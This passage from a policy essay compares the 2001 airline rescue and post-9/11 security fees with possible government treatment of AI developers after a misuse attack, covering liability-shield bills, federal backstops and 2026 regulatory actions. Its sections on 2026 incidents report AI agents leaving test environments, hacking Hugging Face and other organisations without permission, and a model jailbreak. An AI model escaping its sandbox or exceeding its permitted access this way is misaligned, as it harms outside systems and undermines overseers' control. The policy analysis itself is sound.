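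Hotels, restaurants and car rental firms also asked for help. Fitzgerald thought they failed because they "did not quite have the effective lobbying team" that the airlines had. Insurers were more discreet. Reason's *Fly the Federalized Skies* quotes an industry spokeswoman who denied that insurers were asking for anything, and a Democratic aide who said they were telling Congress they were next in line. Insurers did not get a federal backstop against terrorism losses until November 2002.

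Good lobbying explains only part of this. In August 2001 the same airlines could not stop Congress from holding hearings on how they treated passengers and threatening new rules. Their lobbyists were not much better a month later, but the airlines' insurance was about to lapse, and aircraft might stop flying if Congress did not act before then. The closure of the airspace also gave lawmakers who disliked bailouts a reason to treat the airlines as an exception.

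Lewinsohn adds that Congress had just approved $40 billion in emergency spending and did not want to invite more claims. Lobbying probably mattered most for details such as the amount of cash, where negotiators used Mullin's estimates before anyone had time to check them.

### The new charges for airport security

Before the attacks, airlines had to screen passengers and bags at American airports. Most hired private security companies, which employed most of the country's roughly 19,500 screeners. An airline gained little by paying for better screening than its rivals, since passengers rarely choose a flight based on how well the airline screens.

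The airlines wanted to be rid of security screening. The most visible lobbying against a federal takeover came from the screening companies, which stood to lose their contracts. A month after the attacks, one lawmaker complained in a speech that contractors and lobbyists were delaying action, and named the screening firm Argenbright (Congressional Record, 2001).

The Aviation and Transportation Security Act of November 2001 created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport screening in February 2002. Congress gave the agency two sources of income besides general taxes.

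The first was a fee on passengers, which airlines collected with the fare and passed on to the government. It was $2.50 for each flight a passenger boarded, up to $5 for a one-way trip.

The second was a charge on the airlines, the Aviation Security Infrastructure Fee. TSA could impose it if the passenger fee did not cover TSA's costs, but could not collect more in total than airlines had paid for screening in 2000. Each airline had to declare its screening costs for that year and then pay a twelfth of them every month. The airlines therefore stopped doing the screening but kept paying roughly what it had cost them in 2000, while the government bore the risk that it would become more expensive.

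Airport security became much more expensive after 9/11. In fiscal year 2004 Congress provided over $3.7 billion for aviation security. GAO's *Aviation Fees* (2005) puts the passenger fee at about $1.8 billion that year and the airlines' charge at $319 million, which left general taxpayers to pay $1.6 billion. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2006) reports lower collections of $1.6 billion from passengers and $283 million from airlines. By either set of figures, the airlines paid less than a tenth of the cost, and passengers and taxpayers split the rest fairly evenly.

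### The dispute over what screening had cost

The airlines' charge gave each carrier a reason to declare a low figure, because every dollar it left out would lower its bill every year. TSA had expected the declarations to total $750 million, but they came to $319 million.

The government's expectation came from the airlines. In August 2001 their trade association told GAO that federal security requirements cost the industry nearly $1 billion a year. Mullin repeated the figure to Congress on 19 September, at a hearing where he argued for the rescue. When TSA later tried to raise the charge, the association said its numbers were "best guesses" that covered all security, not only screening. GAO asked for the evidence and found no documented basis for the $1 billion.

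Congress then told GAO to work out the true cost. In April 2005, GAO published an estimate of $448 million, with a range of $425 million to $471 million. Amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Cost of screening in 2000 | Airlines declared | GAO estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Screening companies and staff | 293 | 334 |
| Charges from airports | 5 | 80 |
| Airlines' own costs | 21 | 34 |
| Total | 319 | 448 |

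More than half of the gap comes from airports' charges, mainly for police officers and checkpoint space. The airlines declared almost none of these charges. The omission could have been deliberate, but GAO also found that the airlines' accounts had never been designed to separate screening from other costs, and five years had passed by the time anyone checked. The airlines probably under-declared their costs, by over a quarter of GAO's estimate. The $1 billion often compared with their figure was a guess about the cost of all security, not just screening, so the comparison makes them look far worse.

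TSA raised the monthly bills of 34 airlines by a total of $8.3 million, or about $100 million a year, according to a later note on GAO's *Aviation Fees*. TSA's *Historical Fee Collection Data* shows that collections rose from $310 million in 2006 to $570 million in 2007. That $260 million increase is far more than the $100 million a year from higher bills, so it probably included back payments.

The airlines challenged TSA's calculation in court, and in 2009 a federal appeals court sent it back because TSA had not subtracted the cost of screening people who weren't passengers, such as relatives who walked travellers to the gate. TSA's consultant then put the 2000 cost at about $420 million, and the court accepted that figure over the one from the airlines' consultant, according to Kaplan Kirsch's *Court Upholds TSA Calculation of Airline Security Fees*. The airlines thus lost most of the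 argument, since $420 million is much closer to GAO's estimate than to the amounts they had declared.

### Refunds, and the end of the airlines' charge

While this dispute was starting, Congress returned much of the money. The Emergency Wartime Supplemental Appropriations Act of April 2003, passed to pay for the war in Iraq, gave the airlines about $2.3 billion, divided according to how much each had paid or collected in security charges. It also suspended both charges from June to September. By TSA's figures, the two charges raised about $2.6 billion in 2002 and 2003 combined.

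Most of that $2.6 billion was the passenger fee, so the airlines were refunded for a charge their customers had paid, and the customers got none of the money. The airlines argued that the fee came out of their own revenue. If a traveller will pay no more than $200 for a trip and $5 of that is a security fee, the airline can charge only $195. This is plausible for 2003, when airlines were struggling to fill seats. It is less convincing in a strong market, where an airline can add the fee to the fare and keep its customers.

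The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 ended the airlines' charge from October 2014. It also raised the passenger fee to $5.60 for a one-way trip, regardless of the number of flights. The fee more than doubled for passengers on direct flights and rose by 60 cents for those who changed planes. Congress sent part of the extra revenue to the general budget rather than to security.

### Controls or costs

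The airlines argued that protecting aircraft from terrorists is national defence, and that the public should pay for it as it pays for the army, because hijackers attack an airliner to hurt the country whose flag it carries. Members of Congress had made a similar point on the night of 14 September. John Shadegg of Arizona, for example, told the House that the country's enemies wanted to destroy its economy. The airlines' argument has some force, because most of the people killed on 11 September were on the ground. Good screening would have saved them as well as the passengers, although they had not bought tickets.

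Soon after the rescue, Reason made the opposing argument that if the government was going to provide airport security, a surcharge on tickets and cargo should pay for it, because markets work best when prices reflect costs. When taxpayers pay for screening, people who seldom fly subsidise those who fly every week, and air travel gains an advantage over trains.

Both arguments have some merit, and together they support splitting the cost between passengers and taxpayers, which is roughly what happened in 2004. Neither is a good reason to excuse the airlines from their own charge. That charge did not rise with the threat, and it was limited to what the airlines had spent on screening before the attacks, when they treated it as an ordinary business expense.

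Before 2001, airlines had to both follow the screening rules and pay for screening, so it would have been hard to tell whether an airline that opposed stricter screening objected to the rule or the expense. The federal takeover separated the two. The airlines had asked the government to run the checkpoints, but they fought over the charge in their declarations and in court. After the attacks, then, they resisted paying for controls much more than the controls themselves.

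The airlines had a reason besides security to want a federal takeover of screening, because it relieved them of a job they had done badly and might have been sued over again. The lack of security duties in the Stabilization Act is poor evidence that the airlines blocked them. Norman Mineta, the Secretary of Transportation, had asked Congress to wait for his review panels to report on 1 October, and DeFazio's motion tied federal screening, which the airlines wanted, to health insurance that they would have had to pay for.

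## The case that governments would protect AI companies

Congress rescued the airlines because it believed the country could not manage without them. One view is that governments would protect AI companies for the same reason after a misuse attack, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause mass harm.

Suppose a terrorist group makes a biological weapon with help from a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and kills thousands of people. The victims' families sue the developer for more than it owns. Its lenders and insurers withdraw, as the airlines' insurers did in September 2001. By then banks, hospitals and the armed forces may rely on the developer's systems, so its failure would add to the harm. Its failure could also weaken the United States in its rivalry with China. Officials would have only days to act, and the industry's lobbyists could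 offer them a finished bill limiting the developer's liability.

Finished legislative text matters because lawmakers in a hurry use what is already available, as negotiators did in 2001 when they used the airlines' own loss estimates.

American officials already treat AI as a strategic industry. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state laws on AI development, citing its "key foreign policy and national security implications", according to the trade site PPC Land (2026). OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft also spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). That sum covers all their lobbying, and liability may have been a small part of it.

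Influence of this kind doesn't prove that lawmakers would protect developers from claims by people harmed in an attack. Illinois is a better test, because its lawmakers considered a bill in 2026 that would have provided that protection.

### The Illinois shield

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, a developer would owe nothing for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than negligence. Victims who could prove only negligence would get nothing from the developer.

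A critical harm had to meet three conditions:

- at least 100 people died or suffered serious injury, or property damage reached $1 billion;
- a frontier model caused the harm or "materially enabled" it;
- the harm came from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

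The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

These conditions leave out some misuse attacks. If a criminal used a model to help design a nerve agent and killed 200 people, the shield would apply. If the same criminal directed the model to break into bank computers and did $2 billion of damage, it probably would not, because a human was in charge and the attack involved none of the listed weapons. The casualty threshold also means that a careless developer could owe damages to all the victims of a chemical attack that killed or seriously injured 99 people, but would owe nothing if there were one more victim. This would remove the threat of lawsuits for the largest disasters, where prevention matters most.

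To qualify for the liability shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its test results. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tested for critical harms, which results would concern it, and how it would respond to them. But the bill set no minimum standard for the protocol, testing or report, required no outside audit, and let the developer redact trade secrets. A developer did not need new documents for a model that it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

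SB 3444 was much more generous to AI developers than Congress's cap was to airlines. If a court had found that an airline's negligence caused $3 billion of damage, and the airline had $1.5 billion of insurance, its insurers would still have paid $1.5 billion. A negligent developer that had met the Illinois conditions would have paid nothing, however much insurance it carried. SB 3444 also lacked a fund for victims like the one Congress set up. The bill was stricter only about recklessness, which would have cost a developer its shield but did not remove an airline's cap.

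### OpenAI, Anthropic and the rival bills

OpenAI testified for SB 3444. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its policy team, warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and wanted state laws to lead towards a federal standard. The bill would have lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it.

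These are arguments for uniform safety rules, which a state can adopt without taking away anyone's right to sue. A better argument for the shield itself is that a developer can't control what millions of users do. Courts accepted a similar argument when they rejected claims against the makers of the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing. But a developer that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, so it has more control than a fertiliser maker. Courts could weigh that control in each case, which the shield would have prevented.

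Legal scholars were mostly scathing. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, Munis (2026) quotes Anat Lior of Drexel University, who said the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

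Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, also opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 3261, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, which also covered chatbots' effects on children. The two bills defined catastrophes similarly but treated developers very differently.

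| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Property damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Published safety plan | Optional, but needed for the shield | Compulsory for large developers |
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year |
| Shield from lawsuits | Yes, unless reckless or intentional | No |
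| Largest penalty for a developer | None specified | $1 million per violation |

SB 3261 also prohibited a large developer from using or releasing a frontier model if doing so would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It defined a large developer as one with revenue of at least $500 million a year, so the penalty for one violation could not have exceeded 0.2% of annual revenue. The risk of being sued would have remained a much stronger financial reason to be careful.

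Neither bill passed. In April Cunningham said it was "highly unlikely" that the final version of SB 3444 would include sweeping liability relief. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that in May Niedermeyer told the state senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for another reason. The Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), shows no vote on the bill before the Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *SB 3261* (2026), also shows no votes on Anthropic's preferred bill, which had the same 22 May deadline.

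Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 3261, had more success with SB 315, which required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it and that the Senate passed it 52 to 5. Governor J.B. Pritzker had signed it by 6 July, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

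Late amendments to SB 315 made clear that it created no civil liability. That helps developers somewhat, because victims can't sue under the new law itself. But victims still seem to have their existing right to sue for negligence, so the protection is far weaker than the shield in SB 3444.

The Illinois episode is mixed evidence for the case that governments would protect AI companies. OpenAI supported a ready-made liability shield, and a senator from the state's governing party sponsored it. But the AI industry split over it, whereas the airlines had made their main requests together through a trade association. OpenAI abandoned the shield within about two months, even though no attack had turned the public against it.

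### Two proposals in Congress

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act in 2025. It would protect AI developers from lawsuits over their software's mistakes if they disclosed how their systems worked, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. It would not protect reckless developers or cover self-driving vehicles. Lummis's office denied that the bill gave AI "blanket immunity" and said that licensed professionals should answer for the advice they give.

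Under the bill, for example, if a doctor relied on an AI system and missed a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. This makes some sense, because the doctor can judge whether to trust the tool and usually has insurance. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an attack, because a terrorist would have no such insurance, and if the law protected the developer, victims might have nobody to sue who could pay damages. The bill is therefore evidence that some lawmakers will limit developers' liability in exchange for disclosure, but it is weak evidence of what they would do after a mass killing.

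The other proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, would restrict the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it in June 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) explains that for three years the draft would preempt state laws regulating AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. In return, developers would have to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, and auditors overseen by the Department of Commerce would check them. A safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

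Suspending state safety rules would not in itself cap damages, since most injury claims rest on the general law of negligence. Preemption could also block those claims, depending on its wording and on the courts. But federal rules can help a defendant even without a cap, as the single federal standard for aviation security helped United in Mary Bavis's lawsuit. A developer that had complied with a federal AI law might argue for the same treatment.

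The industry's case for federal preemption of state AI laws is mostly about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. He argues that conflicting rules hurt small firms most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected to suspending state powers for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

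Congress has so far been unwilling to give the industry what it wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of their draft as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. That November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and let stronger state laws stand. As with the shield in Illinois, the provision most useful to developers got weaker as the bill was revised.

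### The federal backstop

The clearest public discussion of a rescue was about debts rather than damages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested in late 2025 that the government might provide a backstop, a promise to pay losses or debts beyond what private parties can bear. She quickly retreated and later denied that the company wanted a bailout. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the government should not guarantee or bail out AI companies and that the market would deal with OpenAI if its bets were wrong.

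David Sacks, then President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that the country had several leading developers, so others would replace one that failed. The same reasoning applied to any single airline.

The argument that a competitor could take over from a failed company is weaker when a disaster threatens the whole industry. In 2001 insurers cancelled cover even for airlines that had lost no aircraft. If lenders and insurers reacted to a misuse attack by abandoning every frontier developer, there might be no healthy competitor to take over. Sacks was talking about an ordinary business failure, so we can't infer from his refusal what he or his successors would do in that situation.

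OpenAI's position was also less simple than Altman's statement suggested. The Blaze's opinion article *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026) describes a leaked letter in which the company urged the White House science office to provide "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for America's AI industry, partly to compete with China. A company can consistently refuse a bailout for itself while asking for loans to build up factories and power supplies, though cheaper chips and electricity would help OpenAI too.

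By 2026 OpenAI and the Trump administration were discussing a government stake in the company. *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested 5%, which would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation that The Decoder uses. If the government held that stake and a court awarded damages large enough to ruin OpenAI, the government would lose that money too.

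The Decoder warns that a government stake in OpenAI would give officials a shareholder's reason to rescue the company. The Stabilization Board took warrants in airlines only after agreeing to help them, as part of the price. A stake in OpenAI would give officials an investment to protect before any attack. Depending on its terms, it could also give them more power to demand safety measures, but the parties had not agreed on any terms.

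### Has a bailout already begun?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks the rescue has already started. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as government support that prevents a company or industry from collapsing. Its examples are mostly executive actions under Trump:

- direct investment in AI companies;
- tax subsidies and proposed financial support for data centres;
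- faster adoption of AI by government agencies;
- help with foreign sales;
- a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which would supply power to Microsoft's data centres.

Most of these measures don't fit the institute's own definition. They help an industry expand, and the institute doesn't show that the industry would collapse without them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were using up huge amounts of cash, and the institute could argue that developers already depend on public help because they spend so much more than they earn. But the two companies' revenue was also growing fast, and private investors were still buying shares. The Three Mile Island loan is also small for an industry in which one company was worth $850 billion.

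Taxpayers pay for these subsidies, such as a tax credit for a data centre, whereas a liability shield after an attack would take money from the victims. The Stabilization Act contained both kinds of help, in separate titles. AI Now's examples are evidence that the government would give developers something like the airlines' grants and loans, but not that it would cap what victims could claim.

The subsidies could still make a later rescue more likely. A government has more to lose from AI developers failing if it has invested in them, moved its own work onto their systems and promoted their products abroad. But voters who had already paid for data centres might be less willing to pay again.

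### Could a shield pass after a disaster?

The main objection to this view is that a liability shield lawmakers reject in calm times will be even harder to pass after an attack. Illinois senators let SB 3444 die without having to face any victims. After an attack, they would be voting in front of bereaved families who wanted to sue the company asking for protection.

From the start, the public opposed protecting AI companies from liability. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people in its Illinois poll opposed exempting the companies, according to extracts in Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*. The group was not neutral, and its question seems to have been about exemption in general rather than a liability shield with conditions. Even so, the poll would have to be very wrong for most people to have supported exemption.

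The politics also moved against developers after smaller incidents. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had opposed, rather than asking for protection (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were still offering to override state laws, but with a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that each new state law strengthens safety advocates in federal negotiations, so opponents of regulation may already have missed their best deal.

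Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some were probably thinking of electricity bills or jobs, but few are likely to have wanted more help for developers. Opposition to a bailout also comes from both sides. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) urge Democrats to refuse one, and The Blaze makes a conservative case against it. Both arguments mainly concern a financial crash, which would leave no attack victims to compensate.

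People who expect governments to protect AI companies can point to the airlines. Congress was threatening the airlines with new rules in August 2001, but it gave them a liability cap a month later because lawmakers, whatever they thought of the airlines, feared what would happen without them.

Congress also paired the cap with the Victim Compensation Fund, which satisfied critics such as Senator Schumer. SB 3444 offered victims nothing, so its failure is weak evidence of how lawmakers would vote on a cap that came with billions of dollars for the bereaved. A president can also do a good deal for developers through executive action, without a vote, as AI Now's list shows, although limiting people's right to sue would almost certainly take a law.

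This answer is persuasive for an attack that threatened to shut down services people needed that week. It is weaker if the developer could keep operating during the lawsuits, as United kept flying in bankruptcy. It also assumes that everyone would quickly know which company was involved. On 11 September the airlines' role was obvious within hours, but investigators might need months to establish that a model had helped someone make a weapon. By then the emergency could be over, and lawmakers would have time to hold hearings before deciding what the developer deserved.

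## The case that governments would restrict AI companies

Another view is that governments would punish AI companies after a misuse attack and tightly limit what they could release. In September 2001 the airlines were victims as well as defendants, because the hijackers had killed their crews and passengers. A developer whose model helped terrorists make a weapon might lose none of its own people, and many people would see it as one of the weapon's makers.

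Warnings from the industry would make this worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said there had "never been a weapon as powerful" as the latest AI tools in the hands of people with ill intent. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has already used such warnings against the companies, complaining about "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

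The warnings could also hurt a developer in court. The airlines argued that nobody could have foreseen hijackers flying airliners into buildings. Anthropic could hardly make that argument about an attack with biological weapons, because it blocks Fable 5, one of its most capable models, from answering certain questions about biology. A court could treat those blocks as evidence that Anthropic had been careful, but they would also show that it knew about the danger.

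Some conservatives object to blaming the toolmaker. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares it to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. Courts used similar reasoning to reject the claims against fertiliser makers. But the public can blame both the attacker and the developer, and the attackers may be dead, as the hijackers were.

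Most Americans already wanted stricter control of AI. In a poll cited by CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites another poll in which 65%, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. These polls may not predict much about how Congress would act after an attack, since it had also been threatening the airlines before it rescued them.

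### The agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal and carries out the steps itself, using tools such as a web browser. In mid-July, agents built on two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that during tests three of its models had entered three outside organisations' systems without permission. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* describes both incidents.

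Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists several more incidents. In May an attack forced RubyGems, a public library of software, to temporarily stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later attributed the attack to OpenAI agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website that held health information, and reports described attempts on two American agencies and more than 16,500 scans aimed at the United Nations. But according to Keith, OpenAI said its models had read public information on American government sites without obtaining private data or compromising the systems.

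In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI blamed models that had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". No outside criminal had directed the models, so the developer was the obvious party to hold responsible. That would be less obvious after a misuse attack, because a terrorist would have chosen the target.

### What governments did

Governments asked the companies many questions in 2026 but seldom ordered them to change anything.

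| Date | Body | Action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US Department of Commerce | Restricted access to two Anthropic models | Binding, until 30 June |
| Late August | The European Union's AI Office | Requested information from developers | Possible fines for misleading answers |
| 29 September | The White House | Hosted technology leaders as they signed an accord | Voluntary |
| 30 September | A US Senate subcommittee | Held a hearing on AI agents | None |
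| October | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Binding demand for information |

The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the agency wanted records of safety incidents and safeguards, and planned to make senior executives testify under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack someone. The companies must answer the subpoenas, which do not require them to change their models. The investigation could lead to civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including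 Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

The European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models on 2 August, and used it that month to send its first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". More than 30 companies received requests, many of which were about copyright, not safety. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

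The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act covered the incidents, because the models were still in testing (Bot Mutiny, 2026; Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A European Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The companies could challenge that reading in court, but they would have much weaker grounds after an attack that used a model already on sale.

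The Senate subcommittee hearing, which Hawley chaired, ended without agreement on what to do next. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. He also said that OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined to appear before the Senate.

President Trump called the White House accord "morally" binding, but Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told the hearing that companies could stop being morally bound. Trump had also dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", but his administration had issued the only order in the table that stopped a company from offering a model.

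### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get permission before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a similar but less restricted model. Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

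Officials were worried about misuse because they believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) says the government learned of it from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

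The department lifted the order on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* calls the order the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to then. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed, at the government's request, to release its new model first to a small group of approved partners.

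This is the best evidence that governments would restrict AI companies. The government took a major product off the market over a possible misuse, within days of its release and before anyone had shown serious harm, and it didn't need a vote in Congress to do so. If officials did that over a disputed jailbreak, they would probably do at least as much after thousands of deaths.

But Anthropic may have been an unusually easy target. It was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. Anthropic also complied without challenging the order in court, though it was unclear whether the government could lawfully use export controls to regulate access to a model. The order lasted only 18 days, and critics complained that it had given Chinese developers time to catch up, a complaint officials would hear again if they halted models after an attack.

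### Bills that would make developers pay

On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said the heads of AI companies could go to prison. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would also be liable. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop such developers and operators.

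The words "had reason to know" keep a developer from protecting itself by not testing its agents. The bill could therefore apply to a developer whose poorly protected agent helped a criminal shut down a hospital. But it is built on the federal law against computer hacking, so it would not cover a biological attack planned with a chatbot's advice.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader. According to the National Law Review, it would let people sue a developer in federal court when its AI system caused harm by doing something that would be unlawful if a person did it, and it would leave state law in place. The rejected Illinois shield used a similar test to protect developers. Trahan's draft dates from 7 October (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

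It is less clear how the CLAIM Act would treat a model that gave technical advice to a terrorist. A person who gave the same advice might be guilty of a crime only if they knew what it was for. Unless the Act's final text settled this, courts would have to decide what it means for a model to know that.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had published her nearly 300-page Trump America AI Act in March, before the agent incidents. The bill would let victims sue developers for negligence or under strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). State attorneys general could also sue over defective AI systems, PYMNTS reports in *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal ‘Framework’*. A developer that refused federal testing of its most advanced systems could be fined at least $1 million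 a day.

Blackburn's draft would also make developers and deployers (the people or companies that put a system to use) jointly and severally liable, which means a victim could collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. Suppose an attack does $1 billion of damage, and a court treats the attacker as a deployer and finds that the developer contributed. If the attacker has $1 million, the developer could owe the other $999 million. Victims of terrorism would benefit greatly, because attackers can rarely pay.

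Developers are trying to move liability onto their customers. Dickinson Wright cites one large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can shift costs between the provider and its customer, but people injured in an attack would not be parties to the contract. Blackburn's draft would make terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable.

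### Who could stop a dangerous model

In September senators also negotiated over a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, whereas a right to sue helps victims only after the harm is done. Senate Republican leader John Thune worked on the bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, though developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

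Reuters reported that the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, such as a criminal using AI to design a biological weapon. Developers would therefore have gained something from it too.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. The senators had no deadline like the one that led Congress to pass the airline rescue in a week.

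Other proposals would give the power to halt a model to different officials:

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Condition |
|---|---|---|
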